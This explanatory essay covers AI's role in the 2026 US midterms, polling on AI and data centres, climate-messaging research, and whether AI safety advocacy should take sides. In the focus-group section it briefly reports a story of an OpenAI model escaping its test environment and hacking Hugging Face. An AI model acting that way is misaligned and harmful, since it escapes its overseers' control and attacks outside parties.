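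The most surprising result was in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, where Trump's chosen candidate, Graham, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Stan puts the support Graham received from two AI super PACs at $4.8 million, somewhat more than White does. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline". As in Oregon four years earlier, opponents could use a candidate's funding against them. The nickname may not have cost Graham the election, since Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas that night.

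In California, the Guardrails Alliance spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated Jimmy Gomez, a sitting member of the House. Both are Democrats, so a swing between the parties cannot explain the result. However, voters who were angry with Congress may have wanted to replace Gomez for other reasons.

The election will probably make support for AI regulation in Congress more Democratic than Public First intended. The new members include the Democrats Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's broad AI law. Public First had also supported Republicans, but several of them lost in an election that went badly for their party.

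Not every winner will vote as their funders hoped. Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates it helped most, called for federal guardrails and said AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

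### What voters said about AI

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but fewer treated it as a main reason for their vote. A month before the election, 44% of registered voters said AI would be very important to their choice, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked eleventh out of 16 issues, behind the economy at 84%. It was very important to 54% of those supporting Democratic candidates and 34% of those supporting Republicans, a gap of 20 points, compared with 51 points on environment and climate policy.

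Data centres seem to have mattered more than AI in general. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, although roughly nine in ten said the same about the cost of living and about government corruption. In the CNN Voter Poll, which used the stronger word "crucial", fewer than three in ten Democratic House voters said data centres were crucial to their vote, compared with 62% for corruption and 59% for the cost of living. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* reports that 88% of the same voters would oppose a data centre in their community and that 65% thought AI would mostly hurt society.

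That 65% is about the same as NBC's figure for all voters, but the two polls worded the question differently, so the figures don't show whether Democrats were more worried than other voters. In the autumn poll that The Pulse of NH describes, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction.

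Most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, but CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Before the election, a Quinnipiac poll found that nearly three-quarters of voters were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Many of these people evidently gave other things more weight when choosing between two candidates.

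Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, including some in Republican states such as Kansas and North Dakota. Because people could vote on these measures without changing party, the votes are better evidence than the congressional results that opposition to data centres crosses party lines.

### Did AI decide any races?

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, suggests that Republicans' links with the AI industry may have hurt them. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 48% of people who opposed a local data centre intended to vote for a Democrat for the House, and 25% for a Republican.

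Some of that 23-point lead would exist even if data centres had changed nobody's vote. The survey found opposition among 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. If the three groups were equal in size, Democrats would make up 39% of all opponents and Republicans 27%, a difference of 12 points. The researchers still found an association between opposition and support for Democrats after they allowed for party, ideology and demographic traits. But people who had turned against Trump for some other reason may also have turned against the data centres he was promoting, so the association doesn't show which came first.

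A second test is to ask how badly Republicans would have done without AI. Midterms from 1934 onward have on average cost the party in the White House 27 seats in the House and 3.4 in the Senate, according to PJ Media's *Soul Surfing the Blue Wave* (2026). On election night, The New York Times estimated that Republicans had lost 40 House seats and 8 Senate seats, Townhall's *Cooked* (2026) reported. If that estimate is right, they lost 13 more House seats than average and about five more Senate seats.

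The difference can't safely be attributed to AI, because unpopular presidents tend to lose more seats than popular ones. CBS News (2026) put Trump's approval at 38%, lower than in his first term. In the 2018 midterms, when hardly anyone was campaigning on AI, his party lost more than 40 House seats (KIOS, *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups fueled Democrats' big*, 2026), so a House loss of the size estimated in 2026 needs no special explanation. The Senate loss was more unusual, but only about a third of Senate seats come up at each election, so the average is a poor guide to any particular year.

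Voters gave many other reasons for their vote. About four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to Trump, and fewer than two in ten to support him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most thought the war with Iran was a mistake, and more than twice as many said their finances had got worse as said they had improved. The polls could understate AI's influence, because someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may tell a pollster that they voted on the cost of living.

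A rough calculation shows how large the effect might have been. Suppose a Democrat wins by 54% to 46%, and 28% of her voters call data centres crucial. Those voters make up about 15% of the electorate. Most of them would probably have voted for her anyway, but if one in ten would otherwise have chosen the Republican, the issue moved 1.5% of all votes to her. Without it she would still have won, by about 52.5% to 47.5%. The issue added three points to her lead, which could decide a very close race.

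The one-in-ten share is invented, and no published poll measures it. Researchers could estimate it better by comparing the swing in places with a planned data centre with the swing in similar places without one. For now, it is plausible that anger about data centres helped Democrats win a few close contests, but unlikely that it decided control of Congress. The evidence that fears about catastrophe affected the results is even weaker, because exit poll questions were mainly about data centres and harm to society in general.

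Democrats have also not yet persuaded many of their own voters that they could handle AI better than Republicans. In the CNN poll, roughly half of those who had just voted for a Democratic House candidate favored neither party on the issue.

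## Can advocates keep a risk out of party conflict, and should they try?

Many voters still trust neither party on AI, so AI safety advocates may have time to prevent a partisan split like the one over climate change. Most of the methods they could use come from research on climate messages. But that research mainly covers how to win over conservatives after the parties have divided, rather than how to prevent the division.

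### Arguing from the audience's values

*Moral reframing* means arguing for a position by appealing to the audience's values rather than those of the speaker's own side. Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, start from earlier findings that American liberals care more than conservatives about harm and fairness, while conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity. They suspected that environmentalists mostly talk about harm. Coders rated 51 environmental videos on YouTube from 0 to 6 for how much they appealed to each value. The videos averaged 3.66 for harm and 2.21 for purity, and 232 newspaper opinion pieces averaged 2.47 and 1.24.

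Feinberg and Willer then recruited 308 people through Craigslist and gave each one of three texts. The harm text described the destruction of nature, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren coral reef. The purity text described contamination, with pictures of a polluted city and a person drinking dirty water. The third was a history of neckties. The table shows how much higher conservatives scored after the purity text than after the other two.

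| Outcome | Purity text compared with neckties (points) | Purity text compared with harm text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the environment | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Support for environmental laws | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Belief in global warming | 0.42 | 0.64 |

After the purity text, liberals and conservatives no longer differed significantly in their concern for the environment or their support for environmental laws. They still differed over global warming, but less than in the other two groups.

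The "conservatives" in this experiment were close to the political centre. Participants averaged 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), and the results for conservatives are estimates for someone one standard deviation (1.32) above that average. That person would score 4.38, just to the right of the midpoint of 4. It is also unclear why the purity text worked. Feinberg and Willer found that disgust explained part of the effect, but they also suggest that readers may have taken the writer for a fellow conservative. In that case, who readers thought the writer was would have mattered as well as the moral argument.

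Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from two experiments with 1,664 Americans. They justified climate policy by its benefits for the economy, communities or health instead of by the danger of climate change. None of these justifications had a statistically significant effect on support for climate policy or on people's willingness to act themselves. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some estimated effects on policy support were negative, though these could have been due to chance.

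Bernauer and McGrath changed the practical benefits and Feinberg and Willer changed the moral values, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. However, Bernauer and McGrath also failed to reproduce the effect found in an earlier study whose design they had partly copied. They suspect that many similar failures go unpublished. Their experiments could still have missed a small effect. Even if all 1,664 participants had been in four equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 0.14 standard deviations.

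Their explanation is that people have already heard so many arguments about climate change that one more makes little difference. They allow that people who know little about the issue may be an exception. This is mildly encouraging for advocates working on newer risks, though people who are easily persuaded by one frame may be just as easily persuaded by the next. Moral reframing can probably shift some moderates' answers for a few minutes, but neither study tested whether the new opinion lasts when politicians from a person's own party attack it.

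### Messengers from the audience's own party

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, tested whether it matters who corrects a false claim. They showed 1,338 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk an article in which a Republican senator denied the scientific consensus on climate change. One group read only the article. The others also read a correction attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

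Republicans and independents were most likely to be persuaded by a correction about climate science when it came from Republicans. Benegal and Scruggs report in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they* (2018) that the Republican version had up to 15 percent more influence than the scientists' version on views of how serious climate change is. Democrats also agreed more with climate science after a correction from Republicans than after one from Democrats, which we would not expect if people simply followed their own side. Benegal and Scruggs think Republicans who defend climate science may be persuasive because doing so is rare and can end their careers. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

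Only a fifth of the participants were Republicans, or about 67 in each group, so the comparisons among Republicans are imprecise. An earlier pilot with 970 people illustrates the problem. Republicans' average belief that the climate is changing was 6.4 out of 10 after the denial alone, 6.5 with a correction from Democratic politicians, 7.2 with one from scientists and 7.6 with one from Republican politicians. The margin of error on a difference between two of these groups is about 0.9 points. Corrections from Republican politicians were therefore more effective than those from Democratic ones, but the 0.4-point difference between Republican politicians and scientists is within the margin of error. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions*, a later study by Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021), was less encouraging.

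A field experiment provides better evidence. In the summer of 2019, Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues ran online video advertisements for a month in two competitive congressional districts, in Missouri and Georgia. The speakers included Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical Christian who studies the climate, as well as Inglis and a retired Air Force general. The advertisements targeted conservatives who were neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*. The researchers randomly chose which ZIP codes (postal areas) would get the videos, and people in those areas received an average of about seven each. The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people. The Journalist's Resource gives the results by party.

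| Belief about global warming | Republicans without ads (%) | Republicans with ads (%) | Democrats without ads (%) | Democrats with ads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is real | 33 | 40 | 87 | 93 |
| Humans are causing it | 19 | 29 | 76 | 85 |
| It will harm future generations | 25 | 41 | not given | not given |

These are large effects for a month of advertisements, but a campaign can persuade Republicans without bringing the parties closer together. Here, belief rose almost as much among Democrats as among Republicans, so the party gap hardly changed. On whether warming is real, the gap was 54 points without the videos and 53 with them. On whether humans cause it, the gap was 57 points without them and 56 with them.

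The survey included 540 Republicans, so each effect has a margin of error of about 8 points, or somewhat more if people in the same ZIP code tend to think alike. The 16-point effect on beliefs about harm to future generations is well outside that margin, but the 7-point effect on belief that warming is real is within it. Nobody measured how long the effects lasted. The districts were also politically mixed, so the videos might be less effective in a solidly Republican area.

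### Did the advertisements backfire on some people?

Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire*, reanalysed the same data by training a model to predict, from people's age, ethnicity and other traits, who would respond well or badly to the videos. Among the tenth of people with the worst predicted response, who tended to be white and middle-aged, belief in global warming was 45 points lower with the videos than without them. Among the tenth with the best predicted response, it was 64 points higher.

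These numbers are probably far too large because of how Harinen and colleagues tested the model. They created each new sample by drawing 1,600 people at random from the original data, putting each person back after each draw, so many people appeared more than once. They then set aside a fifth of the sample for testing and trained the model on the remaining 1,280 entries. The chance that someone in the test set had no copy in the training set was (1 − 1/1,600)^1,280, or about 45%. The model had therefore been trained on the answers of more than half the people it was tested on.

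Their simpler regressions avoid this problem and give much weaker evidence of harm. Among people aged 55 to 64, belief was about 8 points lower with the videos, but the margin of error is roughly 10 points. Among white respondents it was 1 point lower, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among Black respondents it was 22 points higher, an odd result for videos designed to persuade Republicans. Perhaps the ZIP codes with and without advertisements differed in some way that random assignment did not even out.

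Harinen and colleagues recommend running a small randomised trial before a large campaign, which is good advice even if no message backfired. A message that fails in a small trial does little harm, but a national campaign that fails to persuade voters may also lead them to associate the cause with one party.

### Warning people in advance

Advocates can also try to warn people about misleading claims before they hear them. Bolsen and Druckman (2015) tested this on national samples of Americans in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, a study of fracking and carbon nanotubes. By "politicization" they mean stressing the uncertainty in science to make people doubt that scientists agree, whether or not a party is involved. Some participants read a warning to dismiss such claims before seeing them, and others read a correction afterwards. Both reduced the claims' effect, but warnings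 worked better.

Bolsen and Druckman explain the difference by the order in which people form opinions. People who first learn that scientists agree will judge a later attack on the science by that standard, while people who hear the attack first may be just as sceptical of the correction. In their earlier work, a first message about genetically modified food or nanotubes still influenced how people judged new evidence about ten days later. Corrections should work better when people are trying hard to be accurate, which may happen when a dispute begins to affect their daily lives.

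This method comes closest to prevention, because it works best on subjects about which people have not made up their minds. But the experiment differs from most campaigns about catastrophic risk in two ways. Its scientific information favoured the technologies, so a successful warning made people less anxious and more supportive of using them, whereas advocates of AI safety usually want people to become more concerned. A warning also needs a scientific consensus to defend. Climate scientists agree on the causes of warming, but AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and opponents could easily discredit a campaign that claimed otherwise.

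Warning people about doubts over the science may not stop them from following their party's cues. A Republican could accept that scientists agree about a danger and still oppose a law because Democrats proposed it.

### AI messages in focus groups

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes a case for safety rules that worked with all four groups. The case began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to a recent incident and then to future catastrophes, and ended with specific laws.

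The first version relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, even though Musk had been one of Trump's largest donors in 2024. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and made catastrophic risks seem plausible.

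The groups also reacted differently to the proposed remedies. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation but preferred specific measures, such as government testing of AI systems or a way to switch them off in a crisis, to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Participants in the first round supported the measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. People may back a remedy without believing in the danger that motivated it, as with payments to farmers for storing carbon.

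Focus groups are useful for finding arguments that confuse or annoy people, but not for estimating a message's effect on the public. The participants are few and not a random sample, they can influence each other, and there is no comparison group that hears a different message. Engagious also made several changes between the rounds. It added the Hugging Face story, acknowledged that AI risk can sound like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. News about AI was changing too. The Hugging Face story may well have made the difference, but the tests can't show that.

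A randomised test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a message that raises Republican support for a law from 50% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,600 Republicans who read the message and 1,600 who did not. To detect a five-point narrowing of the party gap, they would need about 3,100 people in each of four groups, or over 12,000 in all. They should also tell some participants that their party's leaders oppose the law, since a message about AI that works only when no politician has objected would be of limited use in an election year.

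### The case for staying nonpartisan

Even if these methods work only modestly, advocates may have to seek support from both parties. In the new Senate, Democrats would still need up to six Republican votes to pass most bills, and President Trump could then veto them. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 13 Republican senators and 62 Republican House members. This is partly why the two AI donor networks each built an arm for each party.

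A measure that one party adopts alone is also easier to undo, as happened with Biden's order on AI. In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the biggest climate law in American history, with no Republican votes. Republicans cut short many of its tax credits in July 2025, again with no votes from the other party.

Some partisan laws last. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 with no Republican votes, and it survived a Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017, partly because millions of people had come to rely on it for health insurance. A law that makes companies test AI systems for dangerous abilities would not have many such defenders, because most people would never notice it working.

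Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Being Nonpartisan* argues that party conflict also harms a movement from within. Once a cause becomes a mark of identity, its supporters defend their status instead of seeking the truth, and people who share its aims but not its politics stay away. The essay advises advocates to avoid identifying with an existing political tribe, to welcome people who disagree in good faith, and not to build their case on grand themes such as the evils of capitalism or the decay of morals. Advocates can be nonpartisan in this sense without holding moderate views.

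Identity-protective cognition gives some reason to believe this, but the advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because a theme that puts off one audience may be the best way to reach another. The essay lists "the defilement of nature" among the themes that alienate people, yet an appeal to purity won over the moderate conservatives in Feinberg and Willer's experiment.

Advocates also don't fully control whether their cause looks partisan. According to the essay, Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, attacked effective altruism as a "Silicon Valley ideology", and David Sacks reposted an article describing it as a left-wing movement that used AI safety to censor conservatives. The charge was easier to make because few effective altruists are conservative. In a 2019 survey of the movement, fewer than 1% called themselves right-wing. Such a group may need prominent conservative members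 to convince people that it is nonpartisan.

Some AI safety advocates want their colleagues to go further and stop commenting in public on unrelated subjects, such as housing or the Middle East. They argue that if an astronomer found an asteroid heading for Earth but spent her spare time arguing about zoning, people would begin to doubt the danger. They also blame climate activists for attaching their cause to too many others. The Zika experiment makes the general idea plausible, because linking the virus to another dispute changed who feared it. But Republican views on climate change shifted alongside messages from national politicians, and there is little evidence that activists' opinions on other subjects contributed much. Advocates would give up little by following the advice, but its benefit is conjecture.

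### The case for taking sides

People who favour taking sides reply that neutrality also has drawbacks. A cause that offends nobody may attract no attention, and politicians of both parties can praise it without doing anything. The Senate passed pandemic laws almost unanimously for years, yet the country was badly prepared for COVID-19. A party that adopts a cause can put it in its platform and press its own members to vote for it. They also argue that if one party is plainly more hostile to safety measures, refusing to oppose that party helps it win.

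Supporters of this view often point to successful movements that were deeply political, such as the campaigns for civil rights, against apartheid and for gun rights. The first two are poor examples of success through one party. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 would have failed in the Senate without Republican votes. In 1986 Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa over President Reagan's veto, which the Republican-controlled Senate voted 78 to 21 to override. Both movements confronted powerful opponents and angered many people, but they won votes from both parties.

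The gun rights movement is a better example. It became closely tied to the Republican Party and has been very successful, above all in stopping new federal restrictions. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so 41 senators can block them. An alliance with one party is therefore much more useful for blocking laws than for passing them. AI safety advocates want to do both, and could rely on Democrats alone to block a federal ban on state AI laws, but not to pass a national testing requirement. In states where one party controls the government, they may be able to pass laws with that party's votes.

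The choice also depends on how soon a disaster might happen. Suppose one party could pass a safety law at once, the other would repeal it after four years, and they kept alternating in this way every four years. A law with support from both parties would take five years to pass and then stay in force. Over the first five years, the one-party law would be in force for four years and the bipartisan law for none. Over 20 years, the one-party law would be in force for 12 years and the bipartisan law for 15. The case for taking sides is therefore stronger for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years than for someone who expects it in a few decades. This example assumes that the friendly party has enough votes to act alone. Democrats will not have those votes in Congress before 2029 at the earliest, unless they change the Senate's rules and win the presidency.

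It also assumes that the fight won't change voters' views. But a law that one party forces through may turn the other party's voters against the idea behind it, and the partisan split over climate change suggests that such a reaction can last for decades.

### Conflict without a party

Advocates can openly fight AI companies without siding with a political party. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues for a mass movement of this kind and blames the AI safety movement's weakness on years of private meetings between researchers, executives and officials. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race attracted at most a couple of hundred people, nearly all white and mostly men. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's power unless it joined forces with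 people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

Ballot measures against data centres have succeeded in both Republican and Democratic states, which supports McCoy. In the Engagious groups, present-day problems were a good way to introduce future ones. But McCoy's description of the enemy as "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" is close to how many Democrats already talk about business. Republicans may hear it as the other side's language, even if they dislike the companies too.

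Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, has a different objection. He fears that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will stop campaigning about the risk of extinction. That risk matters most to the movement's founders but ranks last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites. He also thinks the movement's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could damage both.

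McCoy and Leicht disagree partly about what legislators would do. If a broad coalition demanded a single law covering children's online safety, data centres and tests for catastrophic risks, politicians could pass the popular parts and leave out the tests. The Engagious groups suggest that the tests might be popular too, at least once people have heard the case for them. In a negotiation, though, AI companies would probably fight hardest against the rules that cost them most, and parents who joined the coalition to protect children online might accept a deal without the tests. Advocates could make that less likely by agreeing with their allies in advance which measures none of them will trade away.
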